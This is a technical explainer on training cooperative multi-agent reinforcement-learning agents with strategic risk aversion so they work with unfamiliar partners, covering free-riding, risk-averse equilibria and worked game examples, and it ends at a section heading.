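# Strategic risk aversion as a training objective for agents that must work with new partners

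## Why agents trained together fail with new partners

Artificial agents that train together often score very well, then do badly when one of them is replaced by a teammate, artificial or human, that the other has never met. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different training objective as a remedy for this old weakness. Under the usual objective, an agent tries to maximize its expected reward given how its partner currently behaves. Under strategic risk aversion, it trains against a pessimistic version of that partner, which behaves somewhat worse than the real one.

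Outside the laboratory, agents normally have to work with new partners, because nobody can train all the parties together in advance. A warehouse robot works beside whoever is on shift. Self-driving cars from rival manufacturers meet at the same junction, and several language models may work on the same code.

### How two agents learn to work together

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, usually by giving each available action a probability. In a game with a single move, the agent has nothing to observe, so its policy is a list of action probabilities, which game theorists call a *mixed strategy*.

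When two agents work together, how well one agent's policy performs depends on the other's. J(π₁, π₂) is the pair's expected total reward when the first agent follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. *Self-play* trains both policies together until neither improves. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) note in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that if this training converges, it reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone.

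That is a strong result in two-player chess, Go or poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees its player a minimum expected result against any opponent, including one not seen in training. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because an equilibrium there means only that each policy is a best reply to one particular partner. The same policy may do well or badly with any other partner.

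The standard algorithm for this kind of training is independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO). Each agent plays a batch of episodes with its current partner and estimates whether each of its actions led to more reward than it could normally expect from that situation. It then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less. A clipping rule removes the benefit of changing any action's probability very far in a single update, and a small bonus for entropy (randomness in the agent's choices) keeps the agent trying alternatives. "Independent" means that each agent learns separately and treats its partner as part of the environment.

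No step of joint training refers to any partner except the current one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the failure with new partners as a mismatch of objectives, because training maximises J(π₁, π₂) but the test replaces π₂ with a new partner.

### A game with two right answers

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor, and each must swerve to its own left or right. If they make the same choice, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise they collide and each scores 0.

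| | Partner swerves left | Partner swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot swerves left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Robot swerves right** | 0 | 1 |

Early in training, chance leads the pair to favour one side. Favouring the same side raises their score, so training strengthens the preference until the pair always goes left or always goes right. Either way, it scores a perfect 1 and has reached a Nash equilibrium. If a hundred pairs train separately, about half will settle on left and half on right, so robots from different pairs will collide about half the time. Their average score is 0.5, the same as two untrained robots would get by tossing coins. More training cannot help, because every pair already has the highest score the game allows.

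Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers, in which two strangers earn a point each time they pull the same one. With ten identical levers, they can expect 0.1 points per round. If one lever is worth only 0.9, strangers should choose it, because it is the only one that stands out. Agents trained together through self-play never settle on that lever, because they can always agree on one worth 1.

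*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small game in which each player has three actions. Players score 2 if they both choose the first action or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The third action scores 1 whatever the partner does. Agents trained together settle on one of the first two actions and score 2, but in a large population of such agents, pairs that haven't trained together average 0. Agents that always took the third action would score 1 with any partner, giving up 1 point with their training partner to gain an average of 1 point with strangers.

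The same thing happens in games far too large to write down as a table. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, and help each other with a limited supply of hints. The maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with what was then the leading method. With the partners they had trained with, the agents averaged 23.97, and with each other 2.52. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the same hint as an instruction to play the second. (Later methods have closed most of this gap in Hanabi, as described below.)

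### Two names for the problem, and one way to measure it

Researchers first approached the problem from robotics. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) asked for an agent that can collaborate well with teammates it has never met, a task they called *ad hoc teamwork*. Their opening example is a group of strangers with no common language who rush to help an injured cyclist and must work out who can give first aid and who has a phone. In the test they proposed, an evaluator draws a team that is competent at the task from a pool of agents, replaces a random member with the candidate, and records the team's score. The evaluator repeats this over many tasks and teams, and does the same for a rival candidate. The team must be competent because a low score might otherwise only reflect incompetent teammates.

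Hu and colleagues gave the name *zero-shot coordination* to a stricter version of ad hoc teamwork. An ad hoc teammate may study its partners during play and adapt, but in the pure zero-shot case the policy is already fixed when the partners meet. Ad hoc teamwork also allows for any competent teammate, including old software that nobody can change. Zero-shot coordination assumes that the other agents' designers were also preparing for unfamiliar partners, and the goal is to find the learning rule that all the designers should adopt. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies the older, looser idea to language models, with a benchmark in which models must work together without shared training or an agreed protocol.

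Researchers usually measure this failure with a cross-play matrix. They train several pairs of agents separately, sometimes changing only the random seed between runs. Row *j*, column *k* of the matrix holds the score when the first player from run *j* plays with the second player from run *k*, with no further learning. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. The difference between the average self-play score and the average cross-play score shows how much the agents depend on the partners they trained with.

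Cross-play between agents trained from different seeds is a convenient test but a fairly lenient one, because the agents still share their code, architecture and training method. Hu and colleagues treat it as a convenient proxy for play with people, reasoning that agents that fail with partners trained the same way are unlikely to manage with people. But success in cross-play does not show that agents can work with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore goes further by pairing agents from different implementations of the same algorithm.

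### Private conventions and free-riding

A low cross-play score has at least two possible causes. The partners may have formed a private convention, as in the corridor, where they settled on one arbitrary choice and strangers settled on another. Or one partner may have learned to leave the effort to the other, which economists call free-riding.

Qu and colleagues illustrate free-riding with a game in which two players each choose whether to work. Both receive 1 if at least one works and 0 otherwise, and working deducts 0.4 from a player's payoff. When only one works, the worker ends up with 0.6 and the free-rider with 1. Neither gains by switching, because the worker would fall to 0 by stopping and the free-rider would fall to 0.6 by starting. There is also an equilibrium in which each works with probability 0.6, but learning tends to drift away from it because if one player works a little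 more often, the other does better by working less. Qu and colleagues measure the degree of free-riding, δ, as the difference between the two players' expected deductions for working. In the equilibria where only one player works, δ is 0.4.

Take four training runs, and suppose the first player ended up as the worker in runs 1 and 3, and the second player in runs 2 and 4. The cross-play matrix, with the two players' payoffs added together, looks like this:

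| First player from | Second player from run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** (works) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| **Run 2** (free-rides) | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| **Run 3** (works) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| **Run 4** (free-rides) | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

Every pair trained together scores 1.6, while pairs of strangers average about 0.93 because two workers waste some effort and two free-riders get nothing. The good and bad cells alternate in a checkerboard pattern, which Qu and colleagues repeatedly report among agents trained with IPPO and interpret as a sign of free-riding. In real runs the roles fall in random order, so the pattern is less regular than it is here.

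Four runs of the corridor game, alternating between left and right, would also produce a checkerboard, so the pattern alone does not settle the diagnosis. Comparing a cell with its mirror image across the diagonal distinguishes the two cases. In the corridor game, runs 1 and 2 collide whichever of them supplies the first player, so both cells hold 0. In the work game, one cell holds 1.2 and the other 0, because the score depends heavily on which of the two agents the experimenter takes from each run. Forkel and colleagues define the cross-play score as an average over the two seatings, which hides this difference.

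The choice of remedy depends on whether an agent has a safe action. In the work game, working is safe because it earns 0.6 whatever the partner does, but a robot in the corridor has no safe side to choose.

### The existing remedies

The most common remedy is to train an agent with a large and varied population of partners, in the hope that a new partner will resemble one of them. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that this often fails to make agents reliable with unseen partners. Qu and colleagues add that building a good population takes task-specific guesswork and becomes too expensive for large language models. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the environment along with the partners.

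Symmetry-based methods target arbitrary conventions. In *other-play*, the method of Hu and colleagues, each agent trains with a partner whose view of the game has its interchangeable features, such as the colours in Hanabi, shuffled at random, so a convention based on a particular colour no longer helps. This raised the average cross-play score in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with an extra training task. In a trial with 20 members of a board-game club, people averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. However, the designer has to know the symmetries beforehand, and where the options are perfectly symmetrical, as in the corridor, removing the convention leaves the agents with no basis for coordination. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tries to provide one by letting partners read each other's attention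 during play.

Other-play also does little to prevent free-riding. It relabels states, observations and actions, but not players. In the work game, the two actions are not interchangeable, so other-play has nothing to relabel and reduces to ordinary self-play.

Raising the entropy bonus is a simpler way to get similar results. Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of training for games with a shared reward, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy. In Hanabi, ordinary IPPO with a high bonus achieved nearly perfect cross-play between seeds. The shared policy may still be bad, as Forkel and colleagues found in Yokai, another card game. Qu and colleagues also report that tuning entropy alone did not produce reliable cooperation with new partners in two of their test games.

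In the last family of methods, designers fit a model to records of human play and train the agent with it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) traces this practice to 2019 experiments with the cooking game Overcooked. The approach works only for the kinds of play that the records cover.

Strategic risk aversion uses none of this machinery and instead changes the score that the agent tries to maximise. This could plainly help against free-riding. The worst thing a partner can do to a free-rider is stop working, so an agent penalised for that exposure has a reason to do some of the work itself. The benefit is much harder to see in the corridor, because a robot that prepares for the worst partner can only toss a coin, which earns the same 0.5 that mismatched robots already average. Does penalising the bad outcomes that a partner can cause help an agent work with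 a new partner, and what are the drawbacks?

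## The risk-averse objective and what it guarantees

An agent can receive less reward than expected because of its environment, as when a robot's wheels slip, or because another agent acts unexpectedly. Research on cautious reinforcement learning has mostly dealt with the environment. One branch studies robust Markov games. In a Markov game, the standard model of several agents acting over many steps, the current state and all the agents' actions determine the rewards and the probability of each next state. The robust version prepares agents for errors in those probabilities. Two methods for cooperative teams, RMIX (2021) and RiskQ (2023), make agents avoid the risk of a low total reward, but they do not treat the risk from teammates separately.

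Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, gave each agent two kinds of risk aversion, one to the environment and one to the other players. They tried this in a small grid world where two agents walk to their goals past a cliff. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9, but this drops to 0.5 when the agents are close together, so each agent makes the other's walk more dangerous. With a more risk-averse setting, the second agent kept out of the first one's way and did not reach its goal. With a less risk-averse setting, the second agent took the shared path, and the first waited in a corner until the second had passed.

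Qu and colleagues keep only the aversion to other players, which suits their problem, because a new partner leaves the environment as it was.

### Training against an imagined partner

Suppose an agent plays strategy x and its partner plays strategy q during training. Ordinary training maximises U(x, q), the agent's expected payoff. Qu and colleagues replace it with a risk-adjusted value:

V(x, q) = minimum over p of [ U(x, p) + KL(p, q)/τ ]

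Here p is an imagined partner, chosen by a fictitious adversary to make the agent do badly. The KL divergence, Σ p_j log(p_j/q_j), measures how far p is from the real partner, q. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as p puts weight on actions that q rarely takes. Since the adversary is minimizing the total, the divergence penalizes it for moving p away from q. The degree of risk aversion, τ, controls the strength of this penalty. When τ is close to 0, the penalty is strong enough to keep p near q, and V is approximately the expected payoff with the real partner. Increasing τ weakens the penalty, so the agent prepares for something close to the worst case.

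The adversary's problem has an exact solution. Let u_j be the agent's expected payoff when the partner takes action j. At the minimum, the adversary cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, so u_j + log(p_j/q_j)/τ must be the same for every action it uses. It follows that p_j is proportional to q_j exp(−τu_j). In other words, the adversary multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−τ × payoff) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes the partner's harmful actions more common. Substituting this back gives

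V(x, q) = −(1/τ) log Σ q_j exp(−τu_j)

This is the *entropic risk measure*, written here as a value to maximise rather than a risk to minimise. It is a convex risk measure, which means it satisfies three conditions: a gamble that never pays less than another is never riskier, adding a sure amount reduces the risk by that amount, and a blend of two gambles has no more risk than the average of the two. Mazumdar and colleagues rely on a theorem by Föllmer and Schied (2002), which shows that every convex risk measure equals a worst case over probability distributions, less a penalty. The imagined adversary is therefore another way of describing risk aversion.

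The work game from the previous section, in which one worker is enough and working lowers the worker's payoff by 0.4, shows the effect. Suppose the partner works 90% of the time in training. An agent that always free-rides receives 1 when the partner works and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 0.9. At τ = 2, the adversary multiplies the probability of working by exp(−2), about 0.135, and leaves the probability of idling unchanged, because exp(0) is 1. Rescaling the resulting weights, 0.122 and 0.1, gives a partner who works 55% of the time. Free-riding on that partner would earn 0.55. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.20 for changing the probabilities gives a risk-adjusted value of 0.75.

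| τ | How often the imagined partner works | Risk-adjusted value of free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 77% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.75 |
| 3.4 | 23% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.45 |

Working always earns 0.6, so its value is the same at every τ. Above τ = 3.4, always working is better than always free-riding.

The agent can also mix working and free-riding, and then the number of adversaries it faces matters. *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2025) distinguishes two versions. In the *action-dependent* version, each of the agent's actions has its own adversary. In the *aggregate* version, which Qu and colleagues use, a single adversary plays against the agent's whole mixed strategy. In this example, an action-dependent agent free-rides until τ reaches 3.4 and then switches entirely to working. An aggregate agent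 hedges, because an idle partner hurts it when it free-rides but not when it works. It starts to do some work at τ = 1.8, works 47% of the time at τ = 3.4, and approaches full-time work only as τ grows without limit.

### Adding randomness to reach an equilibrium

If the training partner never idles, the adversary cannot make it idle, because reweighting only multiplies the probability of idling, which is zero. The value of free-riding is then 1 at every τ, so no amount of risk aversion gives the agent a reason to work.

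Qu and colleagues close this gap with the second part of the objective, an entropy bonus like the one in IPPO. Each agent maximises V plus ε times the entropy of its own strategy. Economists use the same device to model *bounded rationality*, meaning that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. A risk-neutral agent with this bonus gives each action a probability proportional to exp(payoff/ε), so no action has probability zero. With ε = 0.1, for example, a player whose partner always free-rides will still idle about 0.25% of the time, and an adversary can increase that probability.

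A *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium* (RQE) is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can raise its own risk-adjusted value plus bonus by changing only its own strategy. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one. Their proof depends on defining players as averse to randomness in what others do, but not to randomness in their own choices. Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010) showed that an equilibrium may not exist when players are averse to both.

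Three older ideas appear at the extremes of the two parameters:

| Degree of risk aversion τ | Bounded rationality ε | What the RQE becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | Nash equilibrium |
| Approaches 0 | Stays fixed | Quantal response equilibrium: players make mistakes but do not fear each other's |
| Approaches infinity | Approaches 0 | Security strategies: each player maximises its worst-case payoff |

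The last row holds only if τ grows faster than 1/ε. If an action would lower the partner's payoff by d, the partner takes it with probability of roughly exp(−d/ε), and the adversary incurs a penalty of about d/(ετ) for making it certain. In the work game, a worker whose partner free-rides loses 0.6 by idling. Suppose τ is always 0.5/ε. Turning the worker into an idler then carries a penalty of 1.2 but reduces the free-rider's payoff by only 1, so the adversary does not do so. The free-riding equilibrium therefore survives however large τ becomes. The outcome depends on the product ετ, which also determines when an RQE is easy to compute.

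### When the equilibrium is easy to compute

Nobody knows an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria in general, even for two players, and complexity theorists have strong reasons to think none exists. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that *no-regret learning* can efficiently find some RQEs in any finite game. In this broad family of simple procedures, each player adjusts its own strategy until, on average, it has done as well as it could have with any single fixed strategy.

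The proof turns each player's imagined adversary into a real player, so a two-player game becomes a four-player game. The Nash equilibria of the larger game correspond to the RQEs of the original. In most games, no-regret learning leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be correlated. But under the right condition, the average strategies from any such equilibrium of the four-player game form a Nash equilibrium, so no-regret learning followed by averaging produces an RQE of the original game.

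For two players, the condition is ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂, where ξ measures how sharply a player's penalty curves compared with the term that keeps strategies random. For two combinations of penalty and randomness term, ξ is 1/τ, and the condition becomes (ε₁τ₁)(ε₂τ₂) ≥ 1. With n identical players, it is ετ ≥ n − 1. Either way, the payoffs do not appear, so a designer who can set τ and ε can meet the condition without knowing anything about the game. It also becomes easier to meet as agents become more cautious. (The permitted range includes settings that reproduce how people played, on average, in 13 laboratory games.)

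Qu and colleagues pair the ordinary KL divergence with entropy, which is neither of these combinations. The first pairs the KL divergence with a *log-barrier*, −Σ log x_j, which penalises rare actions much more heavily than entropy does. The second keeps entropy but reverses the arguments of the KL divergence. No finite ξ is large enough for Qu and colleagues' pair, because the theorem requires ξ to be at least p_j/(τq_j) for every possible p and q, and this ratio has no upper limit as q_j approaches zero. An RQE still exists under their objective, but this theorem does not show that learning will find it.

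The 2024 and 2025 papers also cover Markov games with a fixed number of steps, solving them backwards from the last step. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, extended the approach to games with no last step, where a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each step's reward count for less than the one before. Their method treats the estimated future rewards in each state as the payoff table of a one-move game, finds the RQE of that game, and uses its value to improve the estimates. They require strong monotonicity, a property that pulls the players' strategies towards equilibrium with a strength of at least α. This makes the RQE of each one-move game unique and means that it changes smoothly with the payoffs.

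The repeated updates converge if γ is below α/(α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂)), where A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions and L limits how fast the penalty can change. This is a severe restriction. With two actions each and α equal to L, the guarantee requires γ below 0.15, so a reward two steps away counts for at most about 2% of its original value. A typical γ of 0.99 would require α to be about 560 times L. The proof also requires a penalty that behaves like an ordinary distance, which KL does not because it depends on direction. The KL divergence of a partner who works half the time from one who works 90% of the time is 0.51, but the reverse is 0.37.

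A follow-up by Zhang and Mazumdar, *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026), weakens the conditions on risk aversion and bounded rationality. It proves convergence for an *actor-critic* method, which learns a policy and an estimate of future rewards together. The method updates the policy faster than the estimate, the reverse of the usual practice. The proof covers games with finitely many states, while *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) addresses the case where agents must approximate their estimates.

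### A floor under the payoff with a new partner

None of these theorems concerns new partners, but a simple guarantee follows directly from the definition of V. Because V is a minimum over all imagined partners, it cannot exceed the bracketed expression for any particular one. Let p now be a real partner that the agent has never met. Rearranging gives

U(x, p) ≥ V(x, q) − KL(p, q)/τ

The agent's expected payoff with a new partner is at least its risk-adjusted value in training, minus a penalty for how much the new partner differs from the training partner.

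If the free-rider whose partner worked 90% of the time in training gets a new partner who works only half the time, the KL divergence of the new partner from the training partner is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. At τ = 2, the floor is 0.75 − 0.26, just under 0.50, and the free-rider's true payoff is 0.50. The floor is this close because the new partner closely resembles the one imagined at τ = 2, who works 55% of the time. The floor drops to 0.33 at τ = 1 and 0.35 at τ = 5. In general, the true payoff exceeds the floor by the KL divergence of the new partner from the imagined one, divided by τ.

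The inequality holds for any strategy, including one trained without risk aversion. Anyone who knows x and q can calculate the floor afterwards for many values of τ and keep the highest. Risk-averse training produces a strategy with a high V. For a given training partner and τ, raising V by 0.1 raises the floor by 0.1 for every possible new partner. The entropy bonus slightly reduces this gain, because an agent with n actions may give up as much as ε log n of its risk-adjusted value to act more randomly (0.07 with two actions and ε = 0.1).

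The floor can also be correct but too low to be useful, because the divergence adds up over a long task. If a partner makes 100 choices and shifts from 90% to 50% in each, the total is about 51. This is not a problem if every choice earns its own reward, because V grows at the same rate. But many tasks give a reward only on completion. If success is worth 1 point and failure 0, the floor at τ = 2 is about 25 points below V, which adds no information because the score cannot fall below 0 anyway. Discounting does not remove the problem. Zhang and Mazumdar's 2026 objective sums discounted penalties over time, and at γ = 0.99 a permanent shift of this size also adds up to about 51.

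There is no floor when a new partner does something the training partner never did, even once in a thousand times, because the KL divergence is then infinite. Entropy makes the divergence finite, but the resulting floor may still not be useful. Suppose a robot in the corridor always swerves left after training with a partner that swerved left 99% of the time, and it then meets one that always swerves right. The divergence is only about 4.6, but the robots crash every time, so no valid floor can be above 0.

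### Other ways to limit the imagined partner

Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) reject KL for this reason in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*. They instead let the adversary choose any partner within a fixed distance of the real one. They measure this distance by *optimal transport*, which treats a strategy as piles of earth, one for each action, and calculates the work needed to reshape one strategy into another. Moving probability to an action that the partner never used adds only a finite amount to the distance. The agent's guarantee is its worst payoff against any partner within the permitted distance.

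In one example, a self-driving car approaches a father and daughter who may cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family always waits. A KL adversary could not make this family cross, so it would give the car no reason to slow down. At the other extreme, security strategies leave the car stopped and the family waiting. With a moderate transport distance, the car slows down while the family waits.

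This approach requires the designer to decide how far apart the actions are, for example whether slowing down is closer to stopping or to maintaining speed. Lanzetti and colleagues prove only that their equilibria are no harder to compute than Nash equilibria, which is a much weaker result than the one for RQEs. But they find that the extra robustness often raises everyone's payoff.

Another possibility is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the payoff over the worst cases. Using the worst 20% is equivalent to facing an adversary who can multiply the probability of any action by up to five. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2023) instead penalises the variance in an agent's reward that other players cause. The entropic measure is similar for small τ, because V is then close to the expected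 payoff minus τ/2 times the variance. But a variance penalty also counts unexpectedly high payoffs as risk. With a weight of 1 on the variance, an agent would prefer a certain payoff of 0 to an even chance of 0 or 10, although the gamble can never leave it worse off.

The free-rider shows how the four measures compare. In the second column its training partner worked 90% of the time, and in the third it always worked:

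| Objective | Value if the partner worked 90% of the time | Value if the partner always worked |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, τ = 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 20% of cases | 0.50 | 1 |
| Variance penalty, weight 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Optimal transport, distance 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The settings are not equivalent, so the second column is weak evidence of which measure is the most cautious. In the third column, only optimal transport makes the free-rider account for the possibility that a perfectly reliable partner might be replaced by a less reliable one. Qu and colleagues chose KL partly because standard training methods already use it, so it needs few changes to existing code. With KL, however, they depend on the entropy bonus to keep the training partner making enough mistakes for the agent to learn from.

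## Games in which caution raises cooperation

A cautious agent prepares for a partner who does less than its share. If the best reply to such a partner is to do more, caution makes the agent contribute more. Economists call the players' efforts *strategic substitutes* in games like this, because one player's effort can replace the other's. In the work game, for example, working becomes more attractive the less the partner does. Efforts can also be *strategic complements*, as in the Stag Hunt, where a player's effort is useful only if the partner contributes too. In games of this kind, caution makes the agent contribute less.

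Qu and colleagues prove two theorems about games in which each player receives a shared reward minus a penalty for its own effort. Theorem 4.1 concerns how much the players achieve together, and Theorem 4.5 how evenly they divide the work.

### Two robots with one target

Theorem 4.1 covers *quadratic aggregative games*, in which the shared reward depends only on the sum of the players' efforts. As that sum grows, the reward follows a parabola, rising to a peak and then falling. Each player's private cost grows with the square of its own effort. If all the players have the same τ and ε, the expected shared reward strictly increases with τ over the range for which the equilibrium exists.

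Suppose two robots should together supply a total effort of ā, and let a₁ and a₂ be their own efforts. The first robot's payoff is

−½(a₁ + a₂ − ā)² − ½a₁²

and the second robot's is the same, with a₂ in the last term. Both robots lose out if the total misses the target, but each pays only for its own effort.

Extra effort by the first robot reduces the shared penalty at a rate equal to the remaining shortfall, ā − a₁ − a₂, and raises that robot's private cost at a rate equal to a₁. Without caution, the robot adds effort until these rates are equal, at a₁ = (ā − a₂)/2. If its partner withdraws one unit of effort, the robot replaces half of it, so the efforts are substitutes. A partner without caution follows the same rule, so each robot supplies ā/3 and the pair falls a third short of the target.

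This is too little, even allowing for the burden of effort, because closing the gap benefits both robots but each maximises a payoff that includes only its own benefit. An engineer who set both efforts to maximise the sum of the payoffs would count both robots' benefits and make each supply 0.4ā.

Now make both robots cautious. Because of the entropy bonus, each robot's effort varies at random, and in equilibrium it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance ε/2. The adversary multiplies the probability of each possible effort by exp(τ × shortfall²/2), which makes large shortfalls more likely. The result is another bell curve with a lower mean, and the expected shortfall becomes 1/(1 − τε/2) times as large. If m is each robot's average effort, the robot now balances this imagined shortfall against its own effort:

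m = (ā − 2m)/(1 − τε/2), which gives m = ā/(3 − τε/2)

(The main text of the paper prints ā/(3 − τε), but the payoff formula in its appendix agrees with the version above.)

In the table below, efforts are multiples of ā and the other amounts are multiples of ā². The amounts leave out the cost of randomness, which is the same at every τ.

| τε | Effort of each robot | Shared reward | Private cost | Payoff of each robot |
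|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | −0.056 | 0.056 | −0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.364 | −0.037 | 0.066 | −0.103 |
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.020 | 0.080 | −0.100 |
| 1.5 | 0.444 | −0.006 | 0.099 | −0.105 |
| Approaches 2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

At τε = 1, the adversary exactly doubles the shortfall. This offsets each robot's neglect of the benefit to its partner, so both robots supply the efficient 0.4ā. More caution brings them closer to the target, but the extra effort outweighs the benefit. Above about τε = 1.71, each robot is worse off than it would be with no caution. At τε = 2, the adversary's multiplier grows as fast as the bell curve shrinks, so the imagined loss becomes infinite and the equilibrium no longer exists.

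The shared reward rises from each row of the table to the next, as the theorem requires. In the proof, Qu and colleagues show that its rate of increase with τ is a positive factor times the square of the remaining shortfall. The reward therefore keeps rising as long as the players fall short of the target, which they always do because of their private costs. But the theorem covers only the reward, not the payoffs left after subtracting private costs. Caution improves the payoffs here because the robots were doing too little to begin with, but enough caution makes them do too much.

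Randomness lowers each robot's payoff by a further 0.75ε. Caution can add at most 0.011ā², so the cautious robots do better than two perfectly steady robots without caution only if ε is below about 0.015ā². A designer can meet this condition by making ε very small and raising τ to match, because average effort depends only on the product τε.

The appendix extends the theorem to players with different degrees of caution. The shared reward still rises if only one player becomes more cautious, but that player's own payoff can fall. If the first robot trains with τε = 1 beside a risk-neutral partner, it supplies half the target, and the partner learns to free-ride, cutting its effort to a quarter of the target. Their total rises from 0.67ā to 0.75ā, but the cautious robot's payoff falls from −0.111ā² to −0.156ā², while its partner's improves to −0.063ā².

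Theorem 4.1 has little bearing on whether caution helps robots work with new partners. When the two robots have the same τ and ε, the game has only one equilibrium in which they use normal distributions. If separate training runs converge to it, the robots all learn the same efforts and can change partners without any loss. Showing that caution helps with new partners requires a game in which separate runs can produce different strategies.

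### How free-riding disappears

Theorem 4.5 applies to such games. It covers two interchangeable players with a finite list of actions and the same τ and ε. For any positive δ, no RQE has a degree of free-riding greater than δ once

τ > 2(ε log n + v̄)(c_max − c_min)²/(εδ²)

Here n is the number of actions, and c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest private costs. The range of possible payoffs, v̄, is the highest payoff (the highest reward minus the lowest cost) minus the lowest payoff (the lowest reward minus the highest cost).

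The proof works because extremely cautious players hardly respond to their actual partners. With infinite τ, a player would maximise its worst-case payoff plus the entropy bonus, whatever its partner's real strategy. This maximisation problem has exactly one solution, because the entropy bonus makes a blend of two equally good strategies better than either. Since the players are interchangeable, they have the same solution.

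With finite τ, the partner's strategy still matters, but only through the KL penalty. The entropy bonus makes the partner take every action with probability at least exp(−v̄/ε)/n, so the adversary can impose any behaviour for a penalty of at most (log n + v̄/ε)/τ. As τ grows, this maximum penalty shrinks towards zero, and both players' strategies must move close to the worst-case solution and hence to each other. The greatest possible distance between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√τ, which is why the bound contains δ².

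Qu and colleagues drop a factor of ε in the last steps of the proof. Restoring it changes the denominator from ε to ε², which raises the bound but does not change the conclusion. With either denominator, the bound grows without limit as ε approaches zero. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which free-riding survived at any τ because τ was always 0.5/ε.

The theorem guarantees that the two players have similar costs, but not that they make much effort. Both approach their safest strategy, which in the work game is to work. In a game where effort is risky, the safest strategy may be to do nothing, and two players who both do nothing also have a free-riding degree of zero.

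The work game is simple enough to solve numerically. Qu and colleagues fix ε at 0.2 and vary τ. Let x be the probability that a player works, q the probability that its real partner works, and p the probability that its imagined partner works. A working partner is worth 1 to a player who idles and nothing extra to one who works, so on average it is worth 1 − x. The adversary therefore multiplies the odds that the partner works by exp(−τ(1 − x)):

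p/(1 − p) = exp(−τ(1 − x)) × q/(1 − q)

Working rather than idling changes the player's expected payoff against the imagined partner by 0.6 − p. With the entropy bonus, the player's own odds of working are then

x/(1 − x) = exp((0.6 − p)/ε)

An RQE satisfies both equations for both players. The table shows the solutions. Where a free-riding equilibrium exists, the row shows that one. The last two columns give the average payoff per player, first for partners trained together and then for strangers drawn at random from many training runs. Half of those runs settled on one division of roles and half on the other.

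| τ | First player works | Second player works | Average payoff with training partner | Average payoff with stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 86% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.79 | 72% | 47% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 61% | 61% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 73% | 73% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 79% | 79% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Infinite | 95% | 95% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

With no caution, there are two free-riding equilibria, one for each choice of worker, and a symmetric equilibrium in which both players work 56% of the time. As τ rises, the free-rider does more of the work, which allows the worker to do less. At τ of about 0.83, the two free-riding equilibria merge with the symmetric one, and both players work 60% of the time. This merger is called a *pitchfork bifurcation* because the three equilibria form a fork when plotted against τ.

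The theorem's bound is far above this threshold. The degree of free-riding falls below 0.1 at τ of about 0.79, but for δ = 0.1 the printed formula requires τ above 246, and the corrected one requires about 1,231. The theorem shows that enough caution removes free-riding, but its bound is too loose for a designer to use when choosing τ.

### Who gains when free-riding ends

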